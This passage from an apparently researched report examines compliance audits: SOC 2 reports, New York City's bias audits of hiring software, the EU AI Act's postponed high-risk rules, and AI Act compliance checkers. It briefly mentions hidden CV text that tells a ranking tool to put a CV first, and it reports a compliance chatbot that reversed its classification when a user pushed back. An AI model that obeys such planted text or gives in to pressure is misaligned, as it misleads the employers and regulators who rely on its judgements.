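| Who reads the report | The regulator, usually without acting | The same regulator | Customers' security or purchasing staff, if anyone |

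SOC 2 is closest to the old system in Gujarat, but it is harder to fix, partly because a security report contains many judgements about design, whereas a second team can measure pollution again. Some controls are still easy to recheck. An independent tester could pick 20 percent of reports at random, try to log in without a second proof of identity, and ask for the records of a few former employees. The test would have to come soon after the audit, because the company might later repair a weakness or lose the records. It would also miss many subtler weaknesses.

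The tests would also be hard to fund, because hundreds of customers may rely on one report and none of them has much reason to pay for a test that benefits the rest. A small levy on every report could cover them, much as a levy on public companies funds inspections of their auditors. Without a law, though, vendors who sell cheap reports could refuse to join.

The regulator in Gujarat could shut down a plant when it received an honest report. A company buying software has less reason to look for bad news, because its own staff may be in a hurry to finish the purchase. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026) advises buyers not to treat a SOC 2 report as a formality. DeepDelver says that quite a few large customers never opened the report, but that stricter ones sent questionnaires. Delve's software filled in most of the answers, and falsely claimed that the company selling to them had undergone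 the 200-hour security test. That company lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

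## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Customers create most of the demand for SOC 2 reports, but laws can also require software audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York City became the first place to require them for commercial AI, in July 2023. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an auditor to test some kinds of hiring software for racial and gender bias, and to publish the results. Researchers can therefore read the results, but the law lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

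### What employers must do

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool" that an employer uses to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could therefore use the same CV-scoring program, but only one would need an audit if the other said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews.

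An employer that uses a covered tool must get a new independent audit every year and post a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. According to Employsome, this notice must come at least ten business days beforehand. If an applicant asks in writing, the employer has 30 days to explain what data the tool collects and where the data come from, according to Fisher Phillips. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

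Fines run from 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to 547,500 dollars. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. It also sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Local Law 144 is therefore a process rule that mainly requires a compliance artefact.

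The City Council passed the law in late 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, held two rounds of public comment on the rules and postponed enforcement twice. Employers, auditors and civil rights groups disagreed about which tools the law should cover and who counted as an independent auditor. The department issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcement on 5 July.

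### The impact ratio

Every audit must report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In this invented example, a tool screens 900 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

US agencies have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level, known as the four-fifths rule. A lower ratio suggests that a hiring method may be discriminating and deserves investigation, but it does not prove discrimination. This tool would have reached a ratio of exactly 0.8 if it had selected eight more women, for a total of 128 and a rate of 32 percent.

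Sample size also matters. With 900 applicants, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 500. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. Under federal guidance, agencies therefore look for a statistically significant difference as well as a low ratio, while the city's law requires only the rates and ratios.

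When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide a large gap near the top. Suppose that half the men and half the women in the example score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 90 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, so the ratio of interview rates is about 0.36.

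### What a good ratio can hide

The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool can identify good employees. A program that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1.0 in a large sample. The law also doesn't require figures on age or disability, so a video-interview tool that gave low scores to people with speech impairments could have perfect ratios for sex and race. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which in practice often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

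Averages across many jobs can also hide bias. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, gives the example of a tool that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The two errors can cancel out in the pooled data.

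Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics, whose software then recommended some of them. Overall, it recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data showed a significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, even after the researchers corrected for running hundreds of tests.

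The study doesn't measure how the law worked, because its data end in December 2022, before enforcement began, and about 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race. It does show that a tool can look fine on average across jobs and still fail the usual test for particular ones. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers think auditors are supposed to pool positions this way under the city's guidance.

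### Few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. Most of the employers in the sample were firms that hire Cornell graduates.

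The study cannot show whether the roughly 95 percent of employers without a report broke the law. An employer with no report may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

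When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

An employer also has a reason to hide a bad audit. A ratio below 0.8 on its website could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The decision rule in the first section assumed that a firm without the artefact was certain to be in trouble. Here, publishing the audit can cause the employer more trouble than not having one, so its safest choice may be to publish nothing.

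Some employers appear to have made this choice. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began. The researchers could not find out why, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

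The low numbers probably had little to do with a lack of time. The postponements had given employers six extra months, and the students searched more than three months after enforcement began. Some employers may still have been waiting for an auditor, because few firms offered this kind of audit. But extra time would not have helped any employer that had already decided the law did not apply to it.

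### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

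About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

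Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, sometimes of most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to group *a*, then the group's true selection rate lies between

selected*ₐ* / (applicants*ₐ* + *x*) and (selected*ₐ* + *x*) / (applicants*ₐ* + *x*)

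In the invented example, suppose another 100 applicants, all women, had not given their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 120/500, or 24 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 44 percent and the ratio 1.1.

Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants were instead spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28 percent. The researchers accept that their first assumption is unlikely to hold, but the calculation shows that some of the reassuring ratios are weak evidence against bias.

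Even with the ratios taken as reported, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study's nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to count. The later study also covered more reports. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

The reports were often hard to interpret. In 62 percent of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the tool was used for. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analysis of software from HireVue, a large vendor. Pooled data from several employers may explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how closely the figures reflected JetBlue's own hiring. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor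 divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

Employers hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the reports private.

The yearly deadline also seems to have had a limited effect. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have posted a new report that the researchers didn't find.

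### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, and the public posting of results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

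Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' and campaigners' lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, the group in which an illegally unaudited tool would be found. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and was one of the most frequent auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' data.

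Otherwise, the department relied on complaints. This was unlikely to work, because an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software made the decision. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a company blog, reports two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

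The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, monitor the yearly audits, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

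The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no such power. If the Comptroller is right, the department could search for unaudited tools without a new law.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn (2026). By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's main concerns. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies (The Chief's *As AI threatens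 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). However, there seems to be no public report of a fine under Local Law 144 in 2026.

The law would be easier to enforce if employers could not decide for themselves whether it covered them. Wright and colleagues suggest applying it to any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool. Together these changes would let an inspector treat an unregistered tool as a violation without first working out how much recruiters relied on it.

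### What the law can take credit for

Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law has made a start. It gave auditors a market and a chance to try out methods, and it made figures about some widely used tools public for the first time. They think it may be most useful inside companies, where employers have to measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere.

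Much of the evidence against the audits exists because the law requires publication. Otherwise, outsiders would not have known that an auditor had used random numbers. Publishing even a poor audit is therefore useful, but it has mostly helped researchers. The Cornell students found the reports hard to locate, and none included enough explanation of its figures to help someone decide whether to apply for a job.

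Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Banning discrimination gives an employer a reason to fix a biased tool, although someone still has to discover the bias. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

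Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Employers that dropped their software may have removed a biased tool, but they still had to choose among applicants. If their recruiters were more biased than the software, applicants are now worse off. No law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for recruiters.

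## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules and their postponed date

New York lets employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit, whereas the EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the software and sells it under its own name. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

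### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The table gives each requirement in brief, with an example from software that ranks job applicants' CVs.

| Article | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Notice that career breaks lower a score |
| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Include enough older applicants |
| 11 | Write a technical file before sale and keep it current | Record how engineers trained and tested the model |
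| 12 | Log events automatically | Store when the tool ranked which applicants |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions, including the system's limits | List the kinds of job it suits |
| 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let a recruiter reopen a rejected application |
| 15 | Be accurate, robust and secure | Ignore hidden text that tells the tool to rank a CV first |

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named people responsible for all this work. Most of the duties are process rules. Article 15 is the closest to a performance rule, but it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a number.

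### Who assesses the system

For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit, providers assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control, which does not require an outsider to examine the system before sale.

Providers of biometric software, such as a program that infers emotions from faces, can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, they have this choice only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can write. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

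AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some of those laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow standards. When a product contains AI, manufacturers can do this only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

Late standards therefore cause more trouble for some providers than for others. They leave makers of hiring tools and emotion detectors unsure how much testing is enough, but makers of emotion detectors also lose the right to assess their own systems.

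### One hiring tool, from design to declaration

Suppose a firm with annual sales of 10 million euros makes the CV-ranking tool. The firm first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. A tool that scores people will count as high-risk, but software that only converts CVs to a common format might not. The Commission's guidelines on this question were still a draft in June 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

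The firm sets up its quality management system and starts on the work in the table. Its tests show that the tool ranks women lower because it penalises gaps between jobs. The engineers remove that factor, retrain the model, test it again and put both results in the technical file. Their changes and tests are substantive engineering, and the file is the compliance artefact that documents them. A less careful firm might instead write in its file that it had considered the difference in rankings and found the risk acceptable.

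The assessment itself adds little engineering. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, describes it as the point at which providers find out whether they did the work. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the tool's provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file.

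The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the tool's compliance, and must keep the declaration for ten years. Once it has added the CE mark and registered the tool in an EU database, it can start selling. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

National authorities can inspect the tool after sale. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. This firm therefore risks a fine of at most 300,000 euros. In the first section's invented example, real engineering cost 360,000 euros more than paperwork, so the fine alone would not make engineering the cheaper choice even if inspectors were certain to find the gap. Engineering might be cheaper if the firm also risked an order to withdraw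 the tool or the loss of a few large customers.

The 2026 amendment extended the lower cap on fines to somewhat larger companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as having fewer than 750 employees and, in general, turnover of up to 150 million euros. For a company with turnover of 150 million euros, the maximum fine fell from 15 million euros to 4.5 million.

### The missing standards

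CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write the harmonised standards. Their joint AI committee includes experts from companies, universities and campaign groups. National members vote and comment on each draft in a public enquiry, and a revised version normally goes to a final vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard and cites it in the Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law.

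The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, due by April 2025. The final text of the Act did not appear until July 2024, so the committee worked for over a year from a law that could still change and then had about nine months left. It missed the deadline, and sources differ on the new one. The European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, while a presentation to the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Even by the later date, the committee had finished only one of the requested standards.

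Agreement was also slow. The draft on quality management, one of the more advanced, failed to win enough support in a public enquiry that closed in January 2026. It drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

By then CEN and CENELEC had adopted emergency measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Any draft that passed its public enquiry could also skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition. This looks like the late-stage rush in drug reviews, but here the people rushing were writing the rules, and a mistake in a standard could spread to every product that follows it.

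The next table shows where the work stood in the second half of 2026. It combines Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with a list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The consultation dates for risk management come from DIN (2026), the German standards body, and the target for cybersecurity comes from iTeh's *prEN 18282*.

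| Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in July, in the Official Journal by October |
| Risk management | Draft, German consultation from September to 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | Draft, consultation until 20 August |
| Transparency and human oversight | Drafts still in development in July |
| Bias, and quality of datasets | Drafts, public consultation expected in September |
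| Accuracy and robustness in general | Draft in February, not among the main projects on the July list |

The quality management standard has had legal effect since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This first standard concerns Article 17, so it can help a vendor show that it has proper procedures, but it does not settle how accurate a hiring tool should be or how to test it for bias. Standards on the product itself are still to come. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything."

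The standards on bias and datasets may arrive only just in time. The quality management standard took roughly a year from the start of its public enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. If the drafts on bias and datasets entered public enquiry in September 2026 and take as long, companies could rely on them from about September 2027, three months before the new date for hiring tools. Skipping the final vote could save some time, but a failed enquiry would add a longer delay.

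### Assessment bodies and national authorities

Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that supervise the Act and approve notified bodies, said Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents testing and inspection companies. Taidi told Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, that until those authorities exist, assessment bodies "cannot be notified, and the system cannot fully function." The maker of an emotion detector might therefore have had no standard to follow and no notified body to hire in August 2026.

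Governments also considered giving themselves more time. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland wanted to explore further a German suggestion to extend the deadline for naming authorities or delay court action against countries that missed it.

The 2026 amendment offers a partial remedy. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI inside those products if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The product rules begin about six months later, so authorities will have to process those applications quickly. For AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, the EU's AI Office generally takes over supervision from national authorities.

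It is unclear how many countries and assessment bodies are ready now. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, had market surveillance and assessment before sale on its agenda in September 2026. Brinsa takes this as a sign that the regulator is already at work, but an agenda does not show that any country has enough inspectors.

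### From a conditional date to a fixed one

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards or other support were available. Once it confirmed this, providers of listed uses such as hiring would have had six months to comply, and makers of regulated products would have had twelve. If the support never came, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

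The proposal would have spared companies from having to comply before anyone had told them how. But they would have had no fixed date to budget for, and a provider might have had only six months' warning. It could also have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, since a late standard would have postponed their own duties. Ireland called a fixed extension essential for legal certainty.

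Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the two latest dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The text became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July.

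| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the recitals (the explanatory part of the law), standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which led to costs too high to justify keeping the old date. The recitals also state that the Commission should have support ready "in due time", but the new dates will apply even if it does not. Companies covered by the AI Act got their extra time without having to show any progress, whereas US railways had to meet installation milestones to get extra time after 2018.

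The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient generally falls outside the high-risk duties. It moved most requirements for AI in machinery into the machinery law. Because these rules changed along with the date, regulated products are a poor test of the effect of a later date alone. Hiring tools are a better test because their main duties stayed almost the same.

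### Systems sold before the date

A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies at least another year to use it.

According to the amended law's recitals, a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a system before the postponed date can keep selling identical copies afterward without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

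Two vendors with nearly identical CV-ranking tools could therefore face very different compliance costs. A vendor that first sells its tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without a technical file or a declaration of conformity, while one that starts in January 2028 needs both. The first vendor also has a reason not to improve its tool. If retraining the model to remove a bias against women counts as a significant change, the vendor would have to meet all the duties at once.

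Freezing a design also has drawbacks. Software becomes outdated, and a tool that relies on another company's AI model may have to change when that company retires the model. Large employers may refuse to buy a tool without a declaration of conformity, and laws against discrimination still apply. The exemption is probably most valuable to companies whose products change little from year to year.

### Whether to postpone

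The best argument for postponement is that companies without standards have to guess how to comply. One vendor might check whether its data represent everyone in the EU, another whether they represent past applicants for similar jobs. Both could be acting in good faith, and a standard published a year later could force either to start again. Makers of compliance-checking software have the same problem, since they have to decide what to check for.

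Companies still had some guidance. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and by July 2026 the main international AI committee had published 44 standards of its own on subjects such as data quality and the treatment of bias. Following them does not create the legal presumption that a product complies, but an engineer could have used them to start testing.

Critics of the Commission's proposal worried about the people these systems assess. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The consumer organisation BEUC saw the wider package as deregulation that almost exclusively helped big technology companies. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and wanted bolder changes.

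The postponement also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, though the delay itself may have cost them little. If a firm spent the extra 360,000 euros from the earlier example 16 months too soon, it would lose about 24,000 euros in interest at 5 percent. The exemption for older systems may do these firms more harm, because a rival that releases a similar tool before December 2027 never has to spend the 360,000 euros.

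The postponement also makes the next date less credible. The legal deadline remained 2 August 2026 until the week before, so firms that had done nothing were taking a risk, and the postponement spared them the consequences. In the first section's example, an expected penalty of 500,000 euros was enough to justify the engineering. If the firm now sees an even chance of another postponement, the expected penalty for being unready on the announced date falls to 250,000 euros, and waiting becomes cheaper.

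The case for delay is strong for biometric software and regulated products, whose makers may need a standard or a notified body before they can sell. It is weaker for hiring tools. Their makers assess their own compliance with or without standards, and by August 2026 they could have written instructions, kept logs and let recruiters override the software. Legislators could have kept the old date for those duties and postponed the ones on accuracy and data.

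### What companies did with the extra time

There is very little public evidence on whether companies cut their compliance budgets or stopped projects. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were pleased with the delay, but this doesn't show whether they used the time for better testing or put the work aside.

A study would have to look at spending starting in November 2025, because companies could have slowed down as soon as the Commission proposed the delay. It could compare how much hiring-software vendors spend on bias tests and on legal advice. It could also count new products released shortly before December 2027 and check how many then go unchanged for unusually long.

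## Software that checks compliance with the EU AI Act

Software vendors began selling compliance tools before the harmonised standards were ready. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) collected 45 tools meant to check an AI product against the AI Act. They did this in September 2025, almost a year before the high-risk duties were originally due.

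These tools differ mainly in what they examine. Suppose the CV ranker from the previous section ranks women lower. A questionnaire might ask the firm whether it tests for bias, and the firm can tick "yes". A document checker looks for the test results in the firm's technical file. A behavioural test gives the ranker pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compares the rankings. Only the behavioural test can find a bias that the firm has missed or left out of its file. But it takes the most work, and it can't show whether the firm has trained anyone to override the ranker.

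### Checkers that ask questions

Most free checkers are questionnaires, including one from the European Commission. It asks what the product is for, where the company will use or sell it, whether it has sensitive functions such as biometric identification, and whether the user is its provider. Each answer determines the next question, so a maker of CV software gets different questions from a shop with a chatbot. The final report gives a risk level and a list of duties based on the user's answers, without anyone examining the product.

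From the 45 tools, Tao and colleagues chose 12 that were public, fairly popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight were questionnaires and two were chatbots. The other two were technical tools, one that reads a model's documentation and one that scores its behaviour. The table shows how many of the 12 covered each part of the Act.

| Subject | Questionnaires (8) | Chatbots (2) | Technical tools (2) | All (12) |
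|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk management | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Data quality and bias | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Instructions for users | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The totals of four and five are generous, because a chatbot can discuss almost any article if the user knows to ask about it. Seven of the eight questionnaires covered none of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission's covered the article that requires providers to meet those duties, but none of the articles that set them out.

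A few questions are enough to establish that a product ranks job applicants, but showing that its training data are representative takes evidence. A checker that only promises to classify a product has arguably done its job once it reports "high-risk", and a small firm benefits from learning this early. But the firm may mistakenly treat the report as the end of the work.

### What the 48 reports contained

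Tao and colleagues then wrote six test scenarios and answered the eight questionnaires for each, producing 48 reports. The scenarios were software that reads employees' emotions at work (prohibited), a CV-screening tool (high-risk), a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose AI model, a spam filter and a model used only for research.

The checkers' average report lengths ranged from 46 to 1,023 words. All eight checkers gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four determined the user's role. That is a serious gap, because the company that makes a hiring tool and the employer that uses it have different duties.

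On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a checker's report contained a hedge, such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13 to 23 percent in two collections of mostly scientific text. The software that counted hedges searched for 213 words and phrases, so it could not distinguish vagueness from justified caution. For example, a statement that a product may be high-risk if it ranks applicants is correct but still counts as a hedge. The highest rate, 92 percent, came from the checker with the shortest reports, at about three sentences each, where a single "may" makes a large difference. Tao and colleagues sensibly suggest that the report name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplies it.

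The shortage of practical advice is more worrying. Of the 220 sentences in the reports with words like "must", "should" or "need", 168 (76 percent) gave the reader no step to carry out, and about 135 of those only restated a duty. For example, one checker's advice to the owner of the shop chatbot was to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50, with no explanation of how.

Some tools also gave wrong answers. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban applies to police use in public places. A chatbot running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but the same chatbot running on GPT-5 correctly classified that system as high-risk. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its classification after the user objected. The objection was justified, but a firm could keep objecting until it got the answer it wanted. None of the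 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

The study did not measure how often the checkers were right, since the correct answer can depend on facts that a short scenario leaves out. It covered only free tools and did not follow users to see whether they built safer systems. The researchers collected the tools ten months before the 2026 amendment, so some checkers may have improved since, and others may still show the old dates.

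### Tools that read and write documents

TERE4AI, a free research tool, works from a product's documentation. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, describe how it turns the Act into a list of requirements for one system:

1. Before anyone uses the tool, an AI model breaks the Act into separate duties, and a model from another company accepts or rejects each one.
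2. The tool reads the product's description files and proposes facts about it, such as its field of use. Each fact needs a quotation from the files, and a person can correct it.
3. An ordinary program, with no AI in it, works out the risk level from these facts.
4. The first model writes requirements that fit the product and cite the Act, and the second model checks them.

The third step improves on a chatbot because it always assigns the same risk level to the same facts. In a test on a CV-ranking tool and a program that analyses medical scans, five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements. Most of the experts found nearly all the requirements correct, complete, clear and specific to the product.

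The experts, however, compared the requirements with the wording of the Act. The tool never reads a product's code. For the CV-ranking product, it found three files, which supplied only six of the 44 facts it looks for, and it wrote 126 requirements from these. The requirements may be a good list of work to do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim that a product that follows the list is legally compliant.

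Other tools help a firm write the technical file. *TechOps*, a 2025 paper, offers free templates for documenting data, models and applications. In *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025), legal experts compared their own opinions of such documentation with assessments by software. They found important problems with ChatGPT, in versions that are now old, and a moderate correlation between their opinions and the assessments of DoXpert, a purpose-built tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a list of questions for hiring systems, with questions about software versions and how often the provider reviews its documentation. An inspector can check specific answers like these more easily than a "yes".

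AI can now write convincing excerpts from technical files for products that do not exist. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a cheap AI model to write 120 such excerpts for imaginary high-risk systems, about two-thirds of them meant to show violations of the Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt, and the median plausibility score was 4 out of 5.

The same study tested whether AI models could judge compliance from the excerpts. On a five-point scale, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert for 113 of the 120 excerpts. But o3 mini rated the system as more compliant than the experts did in 54 percent of cases and as less compliant in 2 percent. These were 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, and gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

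A file can describe a test that never took place, so a better reader would not solve the main problem. Under the first section's decision rule, such a file matters most if it stops inspectors from looking further. Marino and colleagues did not test whether this happens, but their excerpts suggest that a plausible file is now only weak evidence that somebody did the work.

### COMPL-AI, from legal principle to score

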